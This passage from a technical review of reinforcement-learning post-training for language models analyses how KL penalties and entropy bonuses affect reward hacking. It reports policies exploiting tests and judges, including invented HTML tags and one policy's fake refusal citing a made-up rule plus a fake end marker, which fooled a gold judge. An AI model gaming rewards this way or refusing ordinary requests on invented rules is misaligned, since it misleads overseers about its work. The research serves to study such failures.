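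The benefit of resets did not carry over reliably to general instructions. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of such instructions, resets had a slightly higher win rate than a fixed reference for a 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% vs. 16.9%), but a lower one at 1.5 billion (27.1% vs. 27.6%) and 3 billion (49.2% vs. 52.8%). When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion model, the fixed reference did better in two of three runs. They stopped these runs early, which may have given resets less time to help.

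### Why a flat optimum might be safer

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to flatter optima, where small changes to the model's parameters barely reduce its reward. Gradient-based training tends to drift toward such optima late in a run, and a long round gives it time to do so. Sharpness, which they measured as the largest loss of reward across 32 random perturbations of the parameters, fell along with the gradient norm.

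Their theoretical argument connects sharpness to errors in the reward model. Suppose that two similar outputs, at most a distance δ apart, can differ in true reward by no more than Lδ. If the proxy gives them scores that differ by more than a larger amount K, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Writing P for the share of such pairs among the policy's outputs, and σ here for the logistic function, they prove

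excess error ≥ 2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P

The excess error is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and one pair in ten affected, it is at least 0.022 nats. A flatter optimum produces fewer of these pairs, so this part of the error shrinks. The researchers then penalized the gradient norm directly, which mostly worked better than resets.

The proof covers policies that choose a point in a continuous space with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of distance between texts under which true quality changes smoothly. Smoothness is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. The researchers acknowledge both problems and also note that an optimum can be flat and still wrong. A length bias might produce such an optimum, because the score may rise gradually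 as a policy adds padding.

### What developers do now

Recent reports differ widely on the KL term. DeepSeek kept it in V3.2 but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics. It also corrected the k3 estimator much as Zhang and Ba do, multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's. The penalty therefore follows the reverse KL for each token, which restrains a rare one-token exploit far more than ordinary k3 does. DeepSeek's advantage formula also omits division by the standard deviation, so the penalty does not weaken when rewards become similar.

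DeepSeek used the KL divergence differently in its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company first trained separate specialists with GRPO, using settings close to its earlier ones. It then replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a single model is trained to imitate more than ten specialists. The loss in that stage is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from the specialists, with no reward term, so the model may also learn any exploits the specialists have learned.

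*GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large open model, removes the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Later training stages can erode skills learned in earlier ones, so the developers finish by distilling from the earlier stages' final checkpoints. Like resetting the reference policy, this anchors the model to policies that reinforcement learning has already changed. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) lists a KL coefficient of 0.0 for both the reasoning and general stages of a trillion-scale model.

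Ackermann and colleagues also list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as trained without a KL penalty. They say that Kimi K2 kept the penalty, but Lambert says that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

Lambert reports that a small KL penalty in TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0). He argues that in long tasks with many turns, the more urgent problem is a mismatch between the policy being trained and the one that generated the samples. GLM-5's training code therefore ignores tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two between the training and generating programs. Such a filter can prevent the errors that Dong and colleagues studied, but it does not pull the policy back toward its original behavior.

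Other researchers still find a penalty necessary. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. Liu and colleagues think that dropping the penalty suits models fresh from pretraining, while a model that already reasons well benefits from keeping it. They also mention that the penalty reduces overfitting to spurious rewards, but developers mostly cite speed, stability and benchmark scores as their reasons.

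Lambert gives two reasons to worry less about removing the penalty. Verifiable rewards are harder to over-optimize than learned reward models, and models trained with reinforcement learning tend to stay fairly close to their starting point even with β = 0. For the second claim, he cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, training on a model's own samples favors those with a low KL divergence from the original. This helps preserve old skills. On the hard task described earlier, however, the nearest policy with a high reward mostly exploits the verifier.

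## What an entropy bonus does when reward no longer distinguishes outputs

Developers who drop the KL penalty remove the only term that ties the policy to its earlier behavior. An entropy bonus keeps the policy from becoming deterministic, which has long helped reinforcement learning in games and robotics, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty because it doesn't depend on how the model behaved before.

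### A pull toward uniform randomness

Suppose a prompt has N possible outputs, and let u be the policy that gives each of them probability 1/N. Then

KL(π ‖ u) = log N − H(π)

Since log N is constant, rewarding the policy by α per nat of entropy has the same effect as penalizing it by α per nat of KL divergence from the uniform distribution u. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) use this identity in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* to analyze entropy and KL regularization together. For a language model, sampling from u produces random tokens.

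Putting u in place of the reference policy in the earlier closed form gives the optimum under an entropy bonus, which Çağatan and Akgün, in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, also derive:

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z

At the optimum under an entropy bonus, outputs with equal reward get equal probability. In the coding example, the sound solution and the exploit both get a reward of 1, so half of the passing outputs are exploits. Under a KL penalty the figure is 2%, because the reference model was 50 times as likely to produce the sound solution as the exploit.

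With both terms in the objective, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) · exp[r(x, y)/(α+β)]

The bonus lowers the exponent on the reference probability below 1, which flattens the reference model's distribution. At β = 0.04, adding a bonus of α = 0.01 raises exploits from 2% to 4.2% of passing outputs, and α = 0.04 raises them to 12%.

The formula applies to exact strings, not to strategies. If the policy can write an exploit in 1,000 ways and an equally rewarded solution in only 10, the exploit gets 100 times as much total probability as the solution. A real solution may instead be more likely when it allows more variation than an exploit that relies on a fixed trick.

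An entropy bonus differs most from a KL penalty on prompts where every sample earns the same reward, because only the regularizers then change the policy. If every sample fails, a KL penalty moves the policy back toward the reference model's ordinary attempts, while an entropy bonus moves it toward gibberish. If every sample passes, the bonus spreads probability over other outputs until some of them fail and the reward starts to counteract it.

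### One good token among 100,000

This pull does more harm because a model's vocabulary is large. Suppose that at one position in an answer, one token is right and each of 100,000 useless tokens would lower the reward by 1. At the optimum, each useless token is exp(−1/α) times as likely as the right one, so together they are 100,000 · exp(−1/α) times as likely. The last two columns of the table assume that every position is like this and that one useless token ruins the answer.

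| α | Probability of a useless token | 1,000-token answers spoiled | 10,000-token answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | practically all | practically all |
| 0.05 | 0.021% | 19% | 87% |
| 0.04 | 0.00014% | 0.14% | 1.4% |

At α = 0.1, the combined probability of the useless tokens is about 4.5 times that of the right one. Halving α nearly eliminates them at any single position, but a long answer has many positions where one could appear. The safe value of α also depends on how much a wrong token lowers the expected reward. If the answer had only an even chance of passing anyway, a token that guarantees failure lowers the expected reward by 0.5, and the 4.5-to-1 ratio returns at α = 0.05.

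Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, attribute the poor results of entropy bonuses in language models to this accumulation. If the bonus moves a probability of ε to invalid tokens at each step, an answer of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with different limits on answer length. On competition mathematics, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it when the limit was 4,096 or more. This is consistent with their argument, although answers can be shorter than the limit. The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a bad token, which is too pessimistic for models that check and correct their own reasoning.

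Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion from a bound on how far a nearly converged policy can fall short of the best reward. An entropy bonus improves one part of the bound but adds a bias of

α · T · log(|A| / |A*|^(1/T))

where |A| is the vocabulary size and |A*| the number of optimal answers. For a 1,000-token answer with one optimal version and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bias is 11,500α. Keeping it below 0.1 would require α to be less than about 0.00001. The bound is a worst case, so larger coefficients need not do that much damage. In a toy problem with 100,000 actions, Shen found that the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one or five were.

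### Why entropy collapses

Without intervention, training against a verifier usually reduces the policy's entropy quickly. When the policy loses nearly all of its randomness, researchers call it entropy collapse. Shen proves that for a simple softmax policy, the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the entropy. A collapsed policy therefore learns almost nothing more from the reward, and its reward curve flattens whether or not its answers are good.

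The standard explanation comes from Cui and colleagues (2025). In the form that Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, adapt from them, one update with step size η changes the entropy by about

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(y), π(y) · A(y))

where the covariance is over outputs that the policy samples and A is the advantage. Entropy falls when the likelier outputs have the higher advantages. Suppose one output has probability 0.9 and earns 1, and the other has probability 0.1 and earns 0. Their advantages, measured from the mean reward, are 0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is +0.036, so entropy falls. If the rare output earns the reward instead, the covariance is −0.036 and entropy rises by the same amount.

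Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive a formula for how an update to a single token changes entropy. If the token's advantage is positive, the update lowers entropy when the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that position, and raises entropy when it is below. A negative advantage reverses these effects. At 0.5 nats, for example, the threshold is 0.61. Hao, Wang and colleagues criticize the covariance formula of Cui and colleagues for treating entropy as uniform across the prompts in a batch. In training runs on three models, the covariance formula's estimates had a correlation of at most 0.05 with the actual change in entropy, compared with about 0.4 for their own formula's estimates. The covariance formula therefore explains the direction of change better than it forecasts a particular run.

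Two experiments support the idea that entropy collapses mainly because training reinforces what the model already does. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause. *UloRL* (2025), a paper on training with very long outputs, attributes the collapse more specifically to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. Leaving those tokens out of training made entropy rise in all three models tested.

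As in the coding example, entropy can rise while a rewarded exploit is rare. Once the exploit is common, further reinforcement lowers entropy, so monitoring only for a drop in entropy would miss the exploit while it is still rare.

Low entropy is also a poor guide to how well a policy performs. Cui and colleagues fitted performance as −a·exp(H) + b, which implies that a policy must lose entropy to score better. But when Jin and colleagues held a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model near its initial entropy, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition still rose, ending above that of a run whose entropy collapsed. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to +0.63 for following instructions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a method called GTPO solved 71% of a standard set of math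 problems, even though its entropy fell close to zero early in training.

### When entropy explodes

Entropy can also rise until the policy is so random that noise swamps the reward signal, which is called an entropy explosion. Wu and colleagues observed a version of this without any entropy bonus when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the DAPO recipe, which loosens the upper clipping limit so that rare successful tokens can gain probability faster. Entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and volatile after step 100 while accuracy stopped improving. Most of the entropy growth came from outputs with negative advantages. This fits the token-level account, because penalizing a likely output spreads its probability over others.

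An entropy bonus can cause the same problem, and a coefficient that is safe for one dataset may be unsafe for another. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, describes two runs with the same coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus in the run on mathematics alone, but rose too much in the run on mathematics and code. The developers adjusted the clipping limit instead. Verma saw both problems in a search agent, whose entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two.

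A policy can also collapse very late in training, when few prompts still produce differences in reward. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a run of a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, a method based on the covariance account that blocks some of the updates most responsible for lowering entropy. At step 3,600 the model's accuracy was still 60.8%, but 400 steps later it was only 0.2%, and it never recovered. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the time of the collapse, most updates contained neither a difference in reward nor any tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. An entropy bonus would still have affected those updates, but it would have pushed the policy toward more randomness.

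### Why a fixed coefficient goes out of balance

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an easy and a hard set of math problems, using several entropy coefficients. The table shows their results alongside those of Huang and colleagues, who also used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

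| Study and task | Coefficient α | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, competition math, up to 512 tokens | 0.0001 and 0.001 | Higher |
| Huang and colleagues, competition math, 4,096 tokens or more | All values tested | Lower |
| Huang and colleagues, Countdown, up to 32 tokens | 0.0001 and 0.001 | Higher |
| Huang and colleagues, Countdown, up to 32 tokens | 0.01 | Down 30 points |
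| Huang and colleagues, Countdown, up to 512 tokens | 0.01 | Down 64.1 points, to almost zero |
| Zhang and colleagues, grade-school math | Increasing, below 0.1 | Lower |
| Zhang and colleagues, competition math | Increasing, below 0.1 | Higher |
| Zhang and colleagues, both datasets | 0.1 | Sudden drop, with much longer answers |

Harder problems benefit from more exploration, so a single entropy coefficient can be too small for some prompts in a batch and too large for others. A coefficient that suits the start of training can also become unsuitable later. In a GRPO run with a constant coefficient, Shen saw entropy hold steady at first and then fluctuate wildly after step 200, while performance leveled off. One likely reason is that the coefficient stays fixed while the reward gradient shrinks, because for more and more prompts all sampled outputs get the same reward.

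These runs show that a constant tuned on one task, answer length or stretch of training is a poor guide to the next, though they don't rule out a constant that works for a whole run. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, still describes the role of entropy bonuses in training language models as unclear.

### Adaptive and clamped bonuses

An adaptive bonus adjusts its coefficient according to measured entropy. Jin and colleagues used a simple version to hold entropy near its initial level. When entropy is below a threshold, the bonus is on and its coefficient grows by a fixed amount at each step. When entropy is above the threshold, the bonus is off and the stored coefficient shrinks.

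Zhang and colleagues set the target at a fixed fraction of the initial entropy, because the starting level varies widely with the model, data and sampling temperature. They also vary the coefficient by prompt. For a prompt with pass rate g, it is

α_t · max(0, ρ − g) / ρ

where α_t is the global coefficient at step t and ρ is a cutoff. With ρ = 0.5, a prompt that the policy never solves gets the full coefficient, one it solves a quarter of the time gets half, and one it solves at least half the time gets none.

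On four math benchmarks, this raised average accuracy over plain GRPO from 43.9% to 51.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 46.0% to 55.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 8.5 and 10 points, respectively. Clip-Cov, which adds no bonus, came within a point on average accuracy for both models, so the benefit may come mostly from avoiding collapse, however that is done.

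A clamped bonus addresses the vocabulary problem by counting entropy only among plausible tokens. Shen keeps a top percentage of tokens at each position, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and computes the entropy of the result. The bonus coefficient adapts to keep this entropy within a range. Huang and colleagues keep either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. They multiply the bonus by log|A| / log|A_TR|, where |A| is the vocabulary size and |A_TR| is the number of tokens kept. With two tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this factor is about 17, so their coefficient of 0.001 is effectively 0.017. Both papers report better results than with an ordinary bonus or none.

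All of these gains are in accuracy or reward-model score, and none of the methods distinguishes an exploit from a sound solution. When the coefficient depends on pass rate, the bonus is zero on prompts where the policy has learned to exploit the tests, because the pass rate there is high. The bonus therefore does nothing to keep the policy producing sound solutions to those prompts. It is strongest on prompts where every attempt fails, and an exploit may be the easiest way to pass those.

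### Rare exploits and lock-in

In theory, an entropy bonus can both spread an exploit and limit it. In the earlier model with two outcomes and natural-gradient updates, the exploit's log-odds v now follow

dv/dt = Δ − αv

The equation no longer contains the reference value v0. While the exploit is less common than the alternative, v is negative and the bonus raises it, but once the exploit makes up more than half of samples, the bonus lowers v. The table starts from an exploit that appears once in a million samples.

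| Extra reward Δ | α | Steps until 1% of outputs are exploits | Steps until half are | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 92 | 138 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 49 | 87 | 99.995% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 17 | 41 | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | never | never | 0.0001% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 110 | never quite | 50% |

An entropy bonus of α = 0.01 cuts the time it takes for the exploit that increases reward to become common by about half. It also spreads an exploit that gives no extra reward, which would otherwise have stayed at one in a million.

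The danger is smaller in practice than in this model, for two reasons. First, the model treats everything except the exploit as a single output, whereas a real bonus spreads probability over a huge number of rare outputs, most of them useless. Second, ordinary gradients shrink with p(1 − p), so a bonus barely raises the probability of an exploit that the policy almost never samples. The calculation is most realistic for a choice between a few plausible continuations, such as whether to fix a bug or special-case the test.

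A clamped bonus does not boost exploits that begin with a very unlikely token, but it can still boost one made of moderately likely tokens, like the earlier six-token exploit.

When an exploit and a sound solution earn the same reward, feedback from sampling can turn a small difference in their probabilities into near certainty. Once the exploit is more likely, the entropy bonus protects the sound solution by pulling the two back toward equal shares. If the exploit earns 0.1 more, sound solutions settle at about 0.7% of outputs with α = 0.02, which is enough for one to appear in roughly 10% of groups of 16. With α = 0.01, they settle at 0.005% and appear in fewer than one group in a thousand. If developers later close the loophole, the reward can reinforce only the sound solutions that the policy still samples. Keeping them at 10% of outputs would take an α of about 0.046, more than four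 times the coefficient that ruined the Countdown runs.

This protection weakens as a policy settles on one kind of output, because the bonus is multiplied by the same shrinking factor as the reverse KL penalty. The bonus also pulls less strongly to begin with. When 99.8% of outputs are exploits, the policy's log-odds are 6.2 away from the even split that the bonus favors and 20 away from a reference that exploited once in a million samples, so at equal coefficients the KL penalty pulls about three times as hard. A clamped bonus that keeps 99% of the probability does even less, because it switches off once a single token's probability passes 99%.

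### Earning the bonus with noise

A policy can also exploit the bonus. A token sampled uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 has an entropy of about 11.5 nats. If the bonus is summed over tokens with α = 0.001, 87 such tokens add as much to the objective as a correct answer with a reward of 1. When a verifier checks only the final answer, a policy could solve the problem and fill the rest of the output with noise without lowering its reward.

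Çağatan and Akgün divided the bonus by the length of the answer to remove the incentive for longer outputs. This limits the bonus to 0.0115 per answer at the same α, but meaningless text still earns a larger bonus than coherent text. The bonus is too small to outweigh a one-point difference in reward, though it can still favor one output over another when their rewards are equal.

Some theoretical work treats regularization as protection against errors in the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the optimal regularized policy is also optimal under a worst-case reward chosen by an adversary. Brekelmans and colleagues work out which changes to the reward this covers. These include lowering an exploit's reward from its score to its true value, but the guarantee is weak when the error is large compared with α. In the coding example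 with α = 0.01, where half of the outputs are exploits at the optimum, their inequality guarantees an average true reward of only about 0.007. The actual average is 0.5 because one exploit and one sound solution share the probability equally, not because the policy is robust.

### Experiments on entropy and reward hacking

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a policy uses a known exploit under different entropy coefficients, although two studies come close. The arguments about spreading and lock-in therefore remain theoretical.

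Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and six entropy coefficients. A separate language model compared their summaries with reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty worked well, every run with an entropy bonus soon over-optimized the reward model. The 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at a tenth of that rate, but it did just as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized even at a twentieth of the original rate and never beat its starting point.

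The entropy bonus that outputs received fell over time in the stable runs and rose in the over-optimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the bonus being part of the reward and growing as an output becomes less probable. It therefore rewards a policy for drifting into strange text, whereas a KL penalty lowers the reward more the further the policy drifts. Tightening the clipping range to 0.0001 did not stop the drift in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

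They also reversed the sign of the bonus to penalize randomness. This prevented over-optimization in the 1-billion-parameter model at the higher learning rate, which suggests that the bonus contributed to the failure there. It did not help the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where small coefficients stalled learning and large ones again led to over-optimization. Each setting had only one random seed, so some of the differences between model sizes may be chance, but the failure of all six coefficients in the larger model is harder to attribute to chance.

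In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured exploit discovery by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The policy wrote strategies for simulated rule systems based on real regulations with known loopholes. After each training iteration, the system added rules to close the loopholes the policy had used. On three of these systems, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy, the researchers varied the entropy coefficient and, separately, the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature makes outputs more random without changing the objective.

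| Setting | Share of known loopholes found |
|---|---|
| No entropy bonus, temperature 1.0 | 70% |
| Entropy coefficient 0.001 | 63% |
| Entropy coefficient 0.01 | 73% |
| Entropy coefficient 0.1 | 67% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 67% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 70% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 80% |

The entropy results show no trend. The scores for each system come in steps of a tenth, so if each has ten known loopholes, the largest difference from the baseline is two loopholes out of thirty. Raising the sampling temperature had a clearer effect and uncovered more loopholes. This fits the idea that randomness helps a policy find exploits, though the entropy bonus may not have made these policies much more random within ten iterations. Because the system kept closing loopholes, no exploit could take over, so the experiment could not test whether a bonus prevents lock-in.

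## Experiments that vary the KL penalty against reward models and judges

Researchers have tested KL penalties against flawed rewards far more often than they have tested entropy bonuses. Such a test needs a second measure of quality, one that training doesn't optimize. Human ratings would be ideal, but tracking a whole run takes many of them, so most studies use a stronger model instead.

### Gold models and early stopping

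Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

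The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, much as human ratings had in the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the score is back at its starting level at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew steadily. A run whose gold score peaked at step 1,000 would therefore have lost all its gains by about step 2,700, if the formula holds that far. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak outward. Using a 6-billion-parameter policy hardly moved it.

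Those runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength in a separate set. At any given divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but the same gold scores. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, so its effect resembled early stopping.

The higher proxy scores fit the closed form, since the optimum of the penalized objective earns the most proxy reward possible at its divergence. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no gain in gold reward. A penalty that acts like early stopping can still be useful during a plateau, because if it holds the policy short of the gold-reward peak, nobody has to know when to end the run. But the reward curve is just as flat when the penalty holds the policy past the peak, where the policy is worse than an earlier checkpoint.

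Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on hyperparameters. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO. PPO already limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, and this limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty did. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### Five penalty strengths against a fine-tuned judge

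Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to judge models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, either directly or after writing out reasoning. The largest judge that predicted scores directly had 14 billion parameters, and its agreement with the gold judge on held-out answers was 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

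Without a KL penalty, most policies trained against direct judges eventually received scores close to 9 from their own judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the 14-billion-parameter judge with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They report similar reward hacking at every value.

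They write that policies reached high scores from the training judge when β was "larger than 0.01". A stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so they probably meant "smaller". If so, the two strongest penalties kept the training judge's score down without protecting the gold score, a worse result than early stopping would give.

Even β = 0.1 may have been a weak penalty in this setup, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which weakens the penalty when scores are close, and this judge gave fractional scores. If the scores for a prompt's answers have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the effective coefficient is 0.01 points per nat. Under an exact reverse KL penalty, a one-in-a-million exploit would then be worth using every time if it gained only about 0.14 points on the ten-level scale.

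Policies trained against the judges that reasoned before scoring earned high gold scores too, but the Llama policy did so by cheating, which showed that the gold model itself could be exploited. The policy refused the request, cited a made-up rule that banned exactly that request, added a fake end-of-response marker and then praised its own refusal. The researchers found this strategy in all 100 or so outputs they inspected. It fooled gpt-oss-120b even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

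Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold for policies capable of manipulating the scorer, and they thought their own models were too weak to do this. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in the runs with reasoning judges, so these runs don't show whether a penalty would have prevented the fake refusals.

### A small judge that the penalty did protect

Ackermann and colleagues got a very different result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. Their judge was an off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct solution and rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. They measured true accuracy with a rule-based check of the final answer and used that check as the reward in separate runs.

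They compared the KL penalty with gradient regularization, the method from the same paper that favors flat optima. For each update, the code computes the gradient g₁ of the loss, shifts the parameters by εg₁ and computes a second gradient, g₂, on the same answers. It then restores the original parameters and updates them with

g = g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁) / ε

The added term, scaled by a coefficient γ, points toward steeper parts of the loss, so gradient descent moves away from them. The formula has no reference policy, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. In a run on harder math problems, computing the second gradient raised the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

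The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| | 0.5B policy, rule-based reward | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule-based reward | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularizer | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

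Training against the judge without a regularizer ruined the larger policy's accuracy. The researchers saw unregularized policies getting undeserved high scores from the judge by adding excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. With a KL penalty, the larger policy ended 18 points above its starting accuracy. Its accuracy was lower with the judge than with the rule-based check by 71 points without a regularizer, 17 with the KL penalty and 8 with gradient regularization.

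The smaller policy gained much less from the penalty. Its 3.5-point improvement is within the variation between random seeds (a standard deviation of 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it). As on the hard task described earlier, the reference model rarely produced successful honest solutions, so staying close to it gave them little advantage over exploits.

The KL penalty's harm is clearest when the reward is a reliable check of the answer. The penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points and the larger one's by half a point. Even this reward was imperfect, because formatting could earn up to 3 reward points and a correct answer only 2. Gradient regularization led to slightly worse formatting but more correct answers.

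Ackermann and colleagues tuned gradient regularization more than the KL penalty. They took β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it for math. They didn't tune γ either, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and kept the better one. They averaged results over several seeds only for the smaller policy. These details can't explain a drop as large as the one from 37.5% to 1.9%, but gradient regularization's 12-point lead over the KL penalty is less certain.

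The experiments on the AlpacaFarm instructions used a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, with β tuned for each model size. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularizer | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
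| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every model size here, but gradient regularization beat it by 1.6 to 3.2 points in all three repetitions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

These results also suggest that a KL penalty does more than stop a run early. The researchers stopped every AlpacaFarm run early based on its win rate during training, yet the unregularized runs still fell 4 to 9 points short of the penalized ones.

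### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues tracked policies for up to 1,200 steps to see whether the gold score eventually fell. The AlpacaFarm results compare selected checkpoints from runs of at most 500 or 1,000 steps. A penalty can improve the best checkpoint without preventing a later decline. A short run may also end before a delayed exploit appears, making it look as if the penalty prevented the exploit.

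The penalties also differed in strength, even at the same β. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and scaled the judge's rating to a range of 2 points, so their penalty per nat was β/2 of that range. The other study did divide by the standard deviation, so its penalty per nat was βσ/9 of the judge's range, where σ is the standard deviation in judge points. The two would be equal only if σ were 4.5, the largest value possible on a scale from 0 to 9. With a more typical σ of 0.5, the penalty at β = 0.05 was nine times as strong in the GSM8K runs as in the other study. The other study's sweep went up to only β = 0.1, so it may not have reached the strength that worked on GSM8K.

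Clipping may also have affected the results. Gao and colleagues used clipped updates, as did Liu and colleagues, and clipping already slows a policy's drift. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so their clipping had no effect and the KL penalty may have made more difference. This is a guess, since none of the three studies varied clipping and the penalty together.

The experiments also differed in their exploits and judges. Strings of brackets and invented tags are improbable in a model's ordinary answers to math problems, so producing them incurs a large KL penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy could also get high ratings on many problems by solving them, so the exploit added little reward. For open-ended requests, a judge may overrate a style that the reference model already uses fairly often. The policy can exaggerate that style with little divergence from the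 reference, and answers that don't exploit the judge may all score lower. A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily make the penalty more effective if its remaining flaws favor the text closest to normal writing.

A direct test would hold the judge and task fixed, express β in units of the judge's score, and continue each run well after reward levels off. It would also need a measure of quality that stays accurate even if the policy learns to exploit the judge.

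Ackermann and colleagues also studied a long run with a reliable reward, training a policy without a regularizer on MATH, a set of harder problems. They tracked accuracy on the question categories that the policy initially solved less than 20% of the time. It rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest categories kept rising slightly. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hard categories reached 16.2% without the later decline. They did not test a KL penalty on this task.

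### Staying close to the reference before reinforcement learning

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue that keeping a model too close to its reference before reinforcement learning makes later reward hacking worse. For the earlier stage they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its β plays the same role as in the KL penalty.

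The researchers trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on GSM8K prompts, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. To measure hacking, they divided the proxy score and true accuracy by their initial values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the proxy ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

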